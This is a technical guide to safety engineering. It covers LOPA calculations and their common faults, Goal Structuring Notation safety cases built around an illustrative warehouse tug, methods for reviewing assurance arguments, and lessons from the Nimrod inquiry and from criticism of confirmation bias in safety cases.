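| No credit for training or fire alarm | 0.019 | 52 years |
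| No alarm credit after a gauge, instrument or operator failure | 0.054 | 18 years |
| No manual shutdown credit in those cases | 0.13 | 8 years |

It is hard to believe that two tanks would produce a fire that endangers someone every eight years. Some of the other entries were probably too pessimistic, and the reviewers said the gauging system's failure rate was. But cutting that rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a year only halves the last figure, whereas the two invalid modifiers had changed the result by a factor of ten. A sensitivity analysis would have shown the company which entries to check first.

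The reviewers judged a SIL 2 safeguard reasonable given the uncertainty in the data, although the calculation gives a requirement of SIL 3 even with the company's uncorrected figures.

### Whether guidance cured the faults

After HSE published its guidance in December 2009, regulators asked depot operators at 50 British sites for new studies based on it. Chambers and Pearson (2011) report in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that some of these studies gave better evidence for their figures, but that many of the old faults remained. Some analysts still counted a gauge's alarm as protection against the failure of that same gauge.

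In one study, a second operator checked the first one's reading of the tank level. The analyst gave each a 0.001 chance of error and multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong reading. HSE's specialists regard 0.001 as very low even for one operator. Two people who work together are also likely to make related mistakes, so a second check may add little protection.

Other analysts counted low staffing on site twice, first to argue that nobody would be near the explosion and then to argue that nobody would die in it. Chambers and Pearson suggest wording each modifier on the assumption that the events in the previous ones have happened. The second modifier is then the probability of death *given that* somebody is in the area when the cloud explodes, which does not depend on staffing levels.

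One engineer did not know where his company's error probabilities came from, only that it had always used them. Looking for a second source is sensible, but values are copied between published tables, so two identical values may well have the same origin.

### Where a layer begins and ends

King (2015), in *LOPA*, describes an alarm for overheating fuel gas. The analysts gave it a PFD of 0.1, straight from the site's reference table. The site's alarm manual listed checking a steam valve, a bypass and the gas flow as the operator's response, but didn't include stopping the heating. It also listed the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, whereas the LOPA team had judged that the event could kill up to 16 people. The operator had only a few minutes to act. King thought a PFD of 1 was more reasonable.

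One team credited a sensor and its audible alarm as a protection layer but left out the operator's response. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) recommends writing out the whole layer, for example "operator responds to the high-pressure alarm by closing the feed valve", so that the PFD covers the alarm, the operator and the valve, and someone tests all three.

Bridges and colleagues, two of whom are originators of LOPA, give relief valves as an example of a boundary drawn too narrowly. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. It often has isolation valves on either side so that maintenance staff can remove it, and it is useless if one of these is left closed. In data from several companies, the relief valves had a PFD of 0.001 to 0.02, while the chance of finding an isolation valve wrongly closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even where it was tagged as sealed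 open. An analyst who looks up 0.01 for the relief valve alone could be wrong by a factor of five. The committee writing the industry's guidelines decided to give such a system a PFD of 0.1 until the site either proves by independent audit that its staff do better or installs something more dependable, such as switches that prevent start-up while the path is closed.

The tug's scanner may have the same problem. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that technicians sometimes forget to remove a maintenance bypass, so the tug runs without the scanner for one week a year. That adds about 0.02 to the scanner's PFD of 0.01, even with no hardware fault, and raises the expected number of strikes from 0.001 to 0.003 a year.

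Bridges and two colleagues regard unsupported values as a major problem throughout the industry. They say analysts pick a figure from a list, and then nobody maintains the safeguard well enough to achieve that figure or tests whether it does. Most companies the three deal with have a testing programme for instruments but none for people's responses to alarms. All three work for a consultancy that carries out LOPAs, and their evidence is what they have seen at clients' sites, not a count of cases.

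They are less concerned about independence, a rule they say is "not often violated, at least not intentionally". This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 review. The samples may explain part of the difference, since one covers clients worldwide and the other covers British fuel depots, but unintentional violations probably explain more of it. An analyst who writes "high-level alarm" in one column and "manual shutdown" in the next may not notice that both depend on the same operator and the same valve. King found a team that had credited two trips against a runaway reaction when both used the same temperature sensors. Analysts can miss shared parts like these when they draw the boundaries of each layer too narrowly.

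### Errors in the other direction

Mistakes can also make a plant look more dangerous than it is. Bridges and colleagues think that the industry tends to overestimate risk and buys safeguards it does not need. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, questions the usual assumption that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously once in ten years. On a site with 200 loops, that would mean a dangerous failure every two or three weeks, which he doubts matches what operators see. He would keep the standard figure but, when a result falls just inside a higher SIL, remember that the figure is conservative. Beedle is a consultant too, and his data on failure rates are informal.

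Very small calculated frequencies deserve suspicion. Bridges and colleagues report that the nuclear industry's licensing calculations put a core meltdown at one in a million years per reactor. They count eight actual meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, three of them unpublished, which is roughly a thousand times the predicted rate. The comparison is rough because it sets licensing calculations against accidents worldwide, including Chernobyl. Bridges and colleagues conclude that a calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year is meaningless, because mistakes by the people who run and maintain all the safeguards will outweigh everything else. If they are right, a LOPA cannot show that a depot meets a target of one in a million, and the tug's target of 0.0001 is at the limit of what the method can support.

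### A reviewer's checklist

| Check | Fault behind it |
|---|---|
| Does each figure come with a reason why it fits this site? | Depots copied values from a standard, and one used invented ones |
| Did the team use a stated method to find the initiating events? | None of the 15 studies described one |
| Do the frequencies match what operators remember? | Company A's ship delivered too much once in 700,000 years |
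| With each layer written out from detection to final action, does any part or person appear twice, or in the initiating event? | Company G credited a failed gauge's alarm |
| Does the operator have enough time and a clear instruction? | The fuel gas alarm had neither |
| Does the PFD include bypasses and isolation valves? | Staff left relief valves isolated |
| Is the safeguard installed, and do test records support its PFD? | Company B credited detectors it had not fitted |
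| Is each modifier a real condition, and does it assume the ones before it? | Company G credited training, and others counted low staffing twice |
| Does the required SIL change when the main figures do? | Only one study in 15 varied any figure |

King suggests looking more closely at the modifiers whenever they together cut the risk by more than a factor of 100. In one analysis, they cut it by a factor of more than 7,000, which would take a SIL 3 device to match.

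If layers actually share parts, rewording the analysis cannot correct it. Bridges and colleagues, like Jahanian, recommend a fault tree, or else an event tree, which follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. In a flowchart on their 2026 poster, the analyst also checks whether they understand the initiating frequencies and the PFDs before deciding whether to do a full quantitative study. Bridges and colleagues expect fewer than 1% of scenarios to need one. Even a fault tree for the tug would need a figure for how often the detector misses people.

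## How to write the argument in Goal Structuring Notation

In a goal structure, each figure from a LOPA table becomes a claim in its own box, and lines connect the box to the evidence for the claim. The rules below come from Version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Volunteers in a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association for people who work in system safety, maintain the standard.

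### Elements and links

GSN has six core elements. Each has its own shape, a unique identifier and a short text.

| Element | Shape | Content | Wording | Example for the tug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, which is true or false | A full sentence | The scanner fails on at most 1 in 100 demands |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | A phrase | Argument over each initiating event |
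| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | A noun phrase | Scanner test log, section 4 |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information needed to understand a goal or strategy | A noun phrase or full sentence | Warehouse floor plan |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A full sentence | The warehouse runs only one tug |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for including a goal or choosing a strategy | A full sentence | Company policy sets this target for severe injuries |

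GSN connects elements with two kinds of arrow. A "SupportedBy" arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the goal, strategy or solution that supports it. From a strategy, it can run only to goals. An "InContextOf" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. One goal or piece of evidence may support several goals.

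Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) note in *Model based system assurance using the structured assurance case metamodel* that some developers attach evidence directly to a strategy. The standard rightly forbids this, because a strategy makes no claim for the evidence to support.

Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. If the tug's top goal has the context "dry floor", every goal below it is a claim about dry floors only.

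When two goals support a third, the author is asserting that the third is true if the other two are. Drawing the arrows in GSN records this assertion but does not make it correct.

A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet supplied an argument for it.

### The six steps

Tim Kelly's method builds a goal structure from the top down. SCSC demonstrates it on an invented factory press.

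1. State the goal. Here it is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant. "Interlocks fitted to machinery" would be a poor top goal, because it describes a means of reducing risk without mentioning the risk.
2. Give the basis for the goal. Contexts refer to documents on the press's design, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" can stay undefined, since the rest of the argument spells out what it means.
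3. Choose a strategy. The example has two, both of them necessary: one argues over every identified operating hazard, the other over compliance with every applicable standard.
4. Give the basis for the strategy. This means attaching the list of hazards and the list of standards.
5. Carry out the strategy. Each hazard and each standard gets a goal, such as one about the drive machinery trapping the operator's hands. The author then returns to step 1 for each new goal.
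6. Cite evidence once a goal is specific enough. An inspection report supports the claim about the safety cage around the drive belts. A second claim, that the press halts if somebody tampers with the cage, still needs more argument.

SCSC compares a strategy to the notes between lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y". The notes help a reader follow the working, which is in the equations.

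If the evidence at the bottom of the argument is missing or too weak, SCSC advises the author to look for more and, failing that, to reduce the claim to what the evidence shows. The author then has to revisit every goal higher up that depended on the stronger claim.

An author who already has evidence, as is usual after a LOPA, can also work upwards from it. The author asks what each document shows, writes that as a goal and looks for a higher goal that several of these would support. After adding each higher goal, the author checks back down for anything missing. In SCSC's example, this check might reveal that nobody has shown the absence of common causes. SCSC recommends this approach only to people with experience of GSN.

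### From the LOPA table to the tug's goal structure

The tug described so far would strike somebody 0.001 times a year, ten times the target of 0.0001, so it could not support its top goal. The target is fixed, so weakening the claim would not help, and the warehouse has to change the tug or its surroundings.

Suppose it marks out a separate walkway, which cuts close crossings from 100 a year to 10. Suppose it also gives everybody a radio tag to wear and fits the tug with a receiver that cuts the power when a tag comes too close. Cutting the power applies a parking brake that is separate from the main brakes. The LOPA team also adds a row for failure of the main brakes. With 10 close crossings a year and a 1 in 2,000 chance that the main brakes are out of order at each, the tug would have 0.005 close crossings a year without working main brakes. The scanner gets no credit in that row because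 it relies on the main brakes. All these figures are illustrative.

| Initiating event | Frequency a year | Scanner | Tag stop | Person fails to step clear | Strikes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a person | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Main brakes fail at a close crossing | 0.005 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Total | | | | | 0.00006 |

In the goal structure, the table's target is the top goal, and each row has a goal beneath the target. Each figure in a row is a goal beneath that row's goal. The strategies describe how the figures are added and multiplied. In the version below, indentation replaces the arrows.

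- G1 (goal): The tug strikes people less than 0.0001 times a year.
  - C1 (context): Operational design domain: this warehouse, dry floor, usual lights.
  - C2 (context): The tug's LOPA table.
  - J1 (justification): Company policy sets this target for severe injuries.
  - S1 (strategy): Argument over each initiating event, adding the results.
    - G2 (goal): The table includes every initiating event that could push the total over the target.
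      - Sn1 (solution): Hazard study record.
      - Sn2 (solution): Near-miss reports for the past year.
    - G3 (goal): Missed people lead to at most 0.00001 strikes a year.
      - S2 (strategy): Argument by multiplying the figures in the row.
        - G5 (goal): People cross close in front of the tug at most 10 times a year.
          - Sn3 (solution): Twelve-month count of close crossings.
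        - G6 (goal, undeveloped): The detector misses at most 1 in 100 of these people.
        - G7 (goal): The scanner fails to stop the tug for at most 1 in 100 missed people.
          - G8 (goal): The scanner detects a person anywhere in the 2 metres ahead of the tug.
            - Sn4 (solution): Detection tests with standing, crouching and lying figures.
          - G9 (goal): A fully loaded tug stops within 1.2 metres of the point where the scanner detects someone.
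            - Sn5 (solution): Braking tests at full speed and load.
          - G10 (goal): The scanner fails on at most 1 in 100 demands overall.
            - Sn6 (solution): PFD calculation from site test records.
          - G11 (goal): The scanner is no more likely to fail when the detector has missed someone.
            - Sn7 (solution): Common cause analysis.
          - G12 (goal): Staff keep the scanner in working order.
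            - Sn8 (solution): Audit of daily checks and bypass records.
        - G13 (goal, undeveloped): The tag stop fails for at most 1 in 10 people whom the detector and scanner have both failed.
        - G14 (goal, undeveloped): At most 1 in 10 people fail to step clear when the detector, scanner and tag stop have all failed.
    - G4 (goal, undeveloped): Failed main brakes lead to at most 0.00005 strikes a year.

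G1 covers one hazardous event. A full safety case for the tug would place G1 alongside goals about battery fires and falling loads, all under a broader goal that the tug is acceptably safe to operate in this warehouse.

The five goals under G7 (detection, timing, PFD, independence and upkeep) are separate because each needs different evidence, and any one can be false while the others are true. A scanner that staff test every morning may still sit too high to detect somebody lying on the floor. A heavier cart would lengthen the stopping distance even if the scanner stayed the same.

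The tag stop needs the same five goals under G13. A GSN goal can have several parents, so most of these goals can also support the brake row. The independence goal can't, because in the first row the tag stop must not fail for the same reason as the scanner, while in the second the parking brake must not fail for the same reason as the main brakes.

The tag stop also deserves the closest scrutiny because it appears in both rows. Doubling its PFD to 0.2 would double the total to 0.00012 and miss the target, while doubling the scanner's PFD would raise the total only to 0.00007. A tag stop also cannot protect somebody without a tag. If more than 1 in 10 of the people who step in front of the tug were visitors or drivers without tags, the claimed PFD would be wrong even if the equipment never broke.

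### Two claims missing from the table

The arithmetic in a LOPA table depends on two claims that the table has no column for. In the tug's structure, these are G11, on independence, and G2, on the list of initiating events.

Multiplying is an inference. For two failures A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The analyst may use the ordinary PFD for the last term only if A does not make B more likely. Suppose 1 in 20 missed people are missed because of dust on the camera, and the same dust always makes the scanner fail. The scanner then fails for 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06, of missed people, which is six times its PFD. The first row rises to 0.00006 and the total to 0.00011, which is over the target, even though the scanner's overall PFD could still be 0.01.

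Each later figure in the row needs the same care, so G13 and G14 refer to people whom the earlier safeguards have already failed to protect. Adding the rows together needs no independence goal, because if a strike belonged to both rows, the sum would count it twice and be too high, which is an error on the safe side.

In an SCSC example, an author records "System has no common mode failures" as context for a goal about a system's failure rate. SCSC recommends making this an assumption instead. That is too lenient for a LOPA, because an assumption is by definition unsupported and independence is often the least certain part of the calculation.

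The list of initiating events raises a similar problem, because the argument depends on the list being complete. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of arguing that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe on the ground, in the air and in the transition between them. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other modes. In one of SCSC's own examples, "All hazards have been identified" is an assumption, while in another a very similar statement is a goal. A goal is better for the tug, since the arithmetic can't reveal a missing row. Hazard studies and near-miss reports can't prove that the list is complete, but a reviewer can examine them as evidence for the goal.

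### Common drafting faults

Most of the faults below are ones SCSC warns about, applied here to the tug.

| Fault | Draft | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is not a claim | Goal: "Scanner testing" | Goal: "The scanner fails on at most 1 in 100 demands." Solution: "Scanner test log" |
| The goal contains two claims | Goal: "The scanner detects people and stops the tug in time." | Two goals, as in G8 and G9 |
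| The wording is too vague to check | Goal: "The tag stop gives a timely response." | Goal: "The tag stop applies the parking brake within 0.3 seconds." |
| The evidence is in a context | Goal: "The scanner fails on at most 1 in 100 demands." Context: "Scanner fault tree" | The same goal, with the fault tree as a solution |
| The evidence does not bear on the goal | Goal: "The detector misses at most 1 in 100 people in this warehouse." Solution: "Test results on street photographs" | The same goal, with results from a trial in this warehouse |
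| The strategy hides a claim | Strategy: "Argument by multiplying the PFDs of independent layers" | Strategy: "Argument by multiplying the figures in the row." Goal: G11 |
| The argument skips steps | G1, supported directly by "The tug has a laser scanner." | The goals between them |

If the street photographs were the only evidence for the warehouse, the author could narrow the goal to what they show: "The detector misses at most 1 in 100 people in the street photographs." The argument would then need another goal, that results on streets carry over to a warehouse, and readers could easily see that this is hard to support. SCSC recommends that the goal directly above any piece of evidence state exactly what the evidence shows.

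Claims hidden in strategies are easy to miss because they read like descriptions. The word "independent" in the faulty strategy asserts what G11 has to establish, but the author can't attach evidence to it there. One test is to delete every strategy from the diagram, which should make the argument less clear but otherwise leave it intact.

SCSC does not always follow its own advice. One of its sample goals begins "3 independent protection systems are in place", which claims both that the systems exist and that they are independent. An inspection could confirm that they exist without showing that they are independent.

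A context can also contain an unstated claim. C1 limits the argument to dry floors. A reader may take this as a definition of where the argument applies, or as an assurance that the tug never runs on a wet floor. Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, found three different interpretations of context in use and warned of serious consequences when people on the same project interpreted it differently. Graydon recommends using contexts only to explain terms. Under that rule, the tug's structure needs another goal, "Staff keep the tug off wet floors."

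### Patterns and modules

The five goals under the scanner would suit almost any protection layer, so it makes sense to write them once as a GSN pattern, a reusable structure with placeholders such as "{Layer} fails on at most {PFD} of demands". A solid ball on a link means that the author repeats the part below it as often as necessary. A hollow ball marks an optional part, and a solid diamond marks a choice between alternatives. SCSC also wants each pattern to have a written description of its purpose, when it applies and what work remains after somebody has used it.

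Version 3 of the standard introduced the template, a kind of pattern. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), it is for arguments in which one fragment would otherwise appear many times. The writer draws the fragment once and supplies a table of values to fill it in. A LOPA table already contains many of these values. A published template must not contain undeveloped goals, and its table must be complete, since a reader can't tell whether a blank cell is deliberate. For the same reason, the scanner's entry in the brake row should be 1 rather than blank.

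Templates reduce the amount of drawing, but they make it easy to repeat a claim without checking it. For a plant with 20 initiating events and three layers, one line of a template would generate 60 independence goals. Each goal would need evidence for its own combination of event and layer.

Modules divide a large argument into parts that different people can maintain. The scanner's manufacturer, for example, might maintain a module about the scanner's reliability. An "away goal" in the warehouse's argument can cite a claim from that module by repeating the claim and naming the module. The manufacturer can publish only the claim and its context, keeping the rest confidential.

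Before relying on the claim, the warehouse has to check that the two contexts match. In SCSC's example, a goal must hold seven days a week but rests on a module that covers only Monday to Friday. Even if the module's argument is good, it doesn't support the goal. Similarly, a manufacturer's PFD for clean indoor air would not support a claim about a dusty loading dock. The warehouse can record these checks in a "contract" between the modules, written as a table or a small goal structure.

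### Confidence arguments and challenges

A reader may accept what a document says and still wonder whether to trust the document. Addressing every such doubt in the main argument would soon make it hard to read, so Version 3 provides assurance claim points. An author draws a small black square on a link, or on an element that refers to a document, and labels it to identify a separate argument about confidence in that link or document.

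In SCSC's example, an insulin pump's safety argument refers to a design document. A square on the document's element leads to an argument that the document is trustworthy, such as that it is the correct version. A square on the link to that element leads to an argument that the document applies to the pump in use, which a patient might have altered. In the tug's argument, a square between G10 and the PFD calculation could lead to an argument that the site's tests would reveal the scanner's faults.

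Rushby, commenting on the proposal behind this notation, accepts such arguments only for evidence. He thinks that the reasons for an inference belong in the strategy's justification, and that a context that only defines a term can't be right or wrong. Whether or not he is right, independence should stay in the tug's main argument, because without it the calculated frequency may be wrong.

The notation for challenges is also new in Version 3. SCSC's summary of the changes refers to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave is the lawyer who reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. An author or reviewer can now draw a dashed arrow from a goal or a piece of evidence to any part of the argument it casts doubt on. That goal or evidence is a defeater, a stated reason for doubt. If the defeater succeeds, a cross goes over the part it defeats. People can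 also challenge the defeater, and if they succeed, the original claim stands again.

Here is a challenge to the tug's list of initiating events:

- G2 (goal, defeated): The table includes every initiating event that could push the total over the target.
  - CG1 (challenging goal): People can step out from behind racking inside the tug's stopping distance.
    - CSn1 (solution): Video from the blind corner at aisle 4.

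No safeguard that works by braking can help these people. If this happens just once in ten years and the person fails to jump clear one time in ten, there would be 0.01 strikes a year, a hundred times the target. The warehouse would have to put railings at the blind corners and add a row for the remaining risk before restating G2.

This defeat reaches the top goal, but others may not. If a goal loses one of its three separate supports, the other two may be enough, although the argument is weaker. SCSC leaves it to expert judgement whether they are enough and recommends writing down the reasons in the accompanying text. When several goals jointly support another, a reviewer who doubts that they are sufficient must challenge the strategy that connects them to that goal, not just one of the arrows. If the author left the strategy out, the reviewer must add one first.

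### Claims-Arguments-Evidence and SACM

The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the London consultancy Adelard. Its claims, arguments and evidence correspond roughly to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions, but its arrows point the other way, from the support up to the claim. Rushby finds a more important difference in emphasis. CAE expects a written justification for each step of reasoning, whereas GSN lets an author omit both the strategy and its justification. He thinks omitting them is dangerous because readers may imagine different reasons. He was writing about an earlier version of GSN, but Version 3 still permits both omissions.

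CAE also offers "building blocks" for common types of step. Each has a side-warrant, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. Rushby shows why side-warrants matter with the example of a step that infers a claim about a whole system from the same claim about each of its parts. This can work for software that must never crash, but showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe.

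Two of the blocks fit a LOPA well. Decomposition would cover the split into initiating events, with a side-warrant that there are no others. Calculation would cover the multiplication, with a side-warrant that the failures are independent. These blocks therefore prompt a CAE author to state both claims, which a LOPA table leaves out. A GSN author can include the same claims, as in G2 and G11, but has to remember to do so.

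The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, for storing arguments as data that different software tools can exchange. A GSN goal becomes a claim in SACM, a solution becomes a reference to a document or other artefact, and a strategy becomes a note on the link between claims. Wei and colleagues, who include leading contributors to SACM, describe what it adds to GSN and CAE, such as a controlled vocabulary and a way to trace each piece of evidence to its source. They also found that existing tools had each defined GSN's data structure differently, so an argument made in one might not open properly in another.

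SACM had no symbols of its own when they wrote, and people still draw their arguments in GSN. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, store their robots' arguments in SACM but display them in GSN, which they say practitioners know better. Their software checks a model of the robot's control program against its requirements and inserts the results into the argument as evidence. A drawing and a folder of test records would probably be enough for one tug in one warehouse, but a manufacturer that revises its control software every few weeks has more to gain from a format that software can update.

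## How to review a goal structure and judge confidence in it

The tug's goal structure left undeveloped the claim that the radio-tag stop rarely fails (G13), and both rows of the tug's LOPA table depend on that claim. Suppose an engineer at the warehouse now develops it in a hurry. The details and figures are illustrative.

- G13 (goal): The tag stop fails for at most 1 in 10 people whom the detector and scanner have both failed.
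  - S3 (strategy): Argument over the equipment and the people who wear the tags.
    - G15 (goal): The tag stop applies the parking brake when a tag comes within 3 metres.
      - Sn9 (solution): Manufacturer's report of 18 trials without a failure.
    - G16 (goal): People in the warehouse wear tags.
      - Sn10 (solution): Site rule on tags.
    - Sn11 (solution): Parking brake data sheet.

### Reviewing the branch in stages

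The SCSC's standard includes a review process based on one that Tim Kelly published in 2007. The process has four steps, each harder than the last, followed by an audit of the evidence. A reviewer who gets stuck at one step should usually stop there, because a sound argument can look weak at the fourth step if its author explained it badly.

To understand the argument, the reviewer first identifies the claims, strategies and evidence and checks that the author has used the symbols correctly. Here the brake data sheet sits directly under a strategy, which GSN forbids.

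Next the reviewer checks the argument's form for circular reasoning, claims without support and evidence with no clear role. Software can do some of these checks. In the tug example, it is unclear which claim the data sheet is meant to support, so the engineer adds a goal above it: "The parking brake stops a fully loaded tug before it reaches the person."

In the third step, the reviewer checks whether the author has said enough for a reader to follow the reasoning. "People in the warehouse wear tags" could refer to staff or to everybody, and could mean that they always wear tags or usually do, so the engineer changes G16 to "At least 95 in 100 people who cross close in front of the tug wear a working tag."

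Only at the fourth step does the reviewer judge whether the support is strong enough. SCSC lists six things to consider.

| Criterion | Question | Problem in the tag branch |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support cover the whole claim? | The site rule applies to staff, but drivers and visitors also cross |
| Dependency | Do separate pieces of support share a weakness? | The trial report and the data sheet use the same estimate of stopping distance |
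| Definition | Are the stated conditions too narrow or too broad? | The trials cover only a half-loaded tug |
| Directness | Does the evidence bear directly on the claim? | A rule tells people to wear tags but doesn't show that they do |
| Relevance | Is it evidence about this system? | The manufacturer tested an earlier receiver, in a hall without steel racking |
| Robustness | How much could change before the claim fails? | The tug misses its target if the tag stop's PFD exceeds about 0.17 |

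The reviewer then audits the evidence by opening each document to check that it exists, contains what the argument needs and comes from competent people. The reviewer also looks for facts that the author left out. Such a fact may rebut a claim by showing that it is false, or undercut it by showing that it doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. In SCSC's example, a car doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit until somebody points out that it is on a private road.

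Suppose a supervisor counts the people crossing in front of the tug for a week and finds 12 in 100 without a tag. That rebuts G16, and G13 too if untagged people are as common among those the detector and scanner miss. The top goal could still hold, because a PFD of 0.12 gives a total of 0.000072 strikes a year, below the target of 0.0001. But to stay within the target, the equipment could fail for only about 5 in 100 of the people who do wear tags.

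An undercutting possibility is that someone missed by both the camera and the scanner is crouching behind a steel cart, which could also block the radio signal. The manufacturer's 18 trials with people in the open would then provide little support for G13. A reviewer can always think of another such possibility, so SCSC advises using judgement about which to pursue.

### How real safety cases have failed

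In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss store for radioactive waste. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections were sound.

They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of GSN about flying aircraft closer together vertically, 14 in two pages about managing European airspace as a whole, and 2 in the waste store's 22 pages of text. The most common fault was evidence that did not bear on the claim. For example, one goal was to show that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of the four claims beneath it were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the airspace case, the conclusion that the whole was safe rested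 on each region being safe, and the argument did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

By the paper's counts, the two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, partly because one reviewer stopped marking a fault that kept recurring. Each found two cases of misleading language in the first argument, but none of them matched. A company that relies on one reviewer should therefore expect to miss many fallacies.

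The sample is small, and the researchers chose cases that outsiders could follow. Both air traffic cases were preliminary. The study does not show whether the systems were unsafe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Greenwell and colleagues drew on the study and on philosophers' lists of fallacies to compile 33 for reviewers to look for. One is arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that there are no other hazards because nobody has evidence of any. The claim becomes reasonable if somebody has searched thoroughly and can describe the search.

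Reviewers could not have saved Nimrod XV230 just by reading its safety argument closely. The Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why a safety case completed the year before the accident had not prevented it.

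Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Nimrod's manufacturer wrote its safety case without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, and that officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reposted summary of the review, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

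That conclusion can support either side in the dispute over safety cases. Haddon-Cave calls them invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them shorter and write them in-house with the people who operate the equipment. But he found the faults of the Nimrod case throughout military safety cases, and he notes that an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier. He also warns that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because its top goal states that the system is safe, and he has seen diagrams yards long whose complexity gave "false comfort".

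### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that writing a safety case leads to confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she uses "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects that people who set out to write one will look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts this first among her criticisms.

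The bias may spread to the regulator. As Andrew Rae summarised this part of her view in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a regulator who reads the company's argument may adopt the company's way of thinking instead of opposing it. Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair because many of those engineers work for the manufacturers.

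However, approval of aircraft software has relied mainly on a fixed list of objectives, 71 of them for the most critical software, and less on whether an argument is persuasive. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to software that failed to meet its requirements, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. That record supports fixed objectives at least as much as it supports safety cases. The weakness of fixed objectives is that they come from experience with earlier systems, and a learned person detector is not much like those systems.

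One reply to Leveson is to change the task. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised the military to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where they are not. A new name will not do much by itself. It matters more that somebody first carries out a hazard analysis that looks for ways the system could hurt people, and that the safety case must then address every hazard found. For the tug, asking "How could somebody without a tag end up in the aisle?" is more likely to reveal the delivery drivers than asking "Why is the tag stop reliable?"

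Another response is to write defeaters, or specific doubts about the argument, into the argument itself. Once these doubts are recorded, a manager has to answer them or visibly leave them open. But an author who believes the system is safe may record only the doubts that are easy to answer.

Independent challenge is an important part of reviewing a goal structure. SCSC suggests that if the approving authority cannot take part early, someone who did not write the argument should play its role and look for what the authority would find unconvincing. Independence isn't sufficient, though. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check the process and ignore the substance, and Kelly has observed that safety case teams often lack the skills to challenge an argument.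 The Nimrod's maintenance crews would probably have been better challengers than another consultant, because they worked on the aircraft.

There is little evidence on whether any of this leads to better decisions. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where GSN began, but their paper *Safety Cases* (2021) treats the question of whether safety cases work as largely unanswered and confirmation bias as a credible objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation affects the argument that people produce. That is useful, but a regulator would rather know whether a safety case makes them less likely to approve a dangerous system. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of whether their list of fallacies helps reviewers, which would test a reviewing aid rather than safety cases themselves. The case for GSN therefore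 rests mostly on experience and on the plausible idea that people find it easier to criticise reasoning they can see.

### A low frequency and confidence in it

A reviewer who has finished all the steps still has to decide how confident to be in the result. It is easy to confuse that confidence with the result itself. "The tug will hit somebody once in 17,000 years" is an estimate of how often something happens. Confidence in the estimate depends on the evidence for it, which may be weak even when the estimated frequency is very low.

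Suppose one manufacturer tests a tag stop 18 times without a failure, and another tests a different model 198 times with 9 failures. If we treat every failure rate as equally likely before the tests, we would estimate 5% for both, and a LOPA table would show the same PFD. But the chance that the true rate is above 10%, the limit in G13, is about 1 in 7 for the first model and about 1 in 270 for the second.

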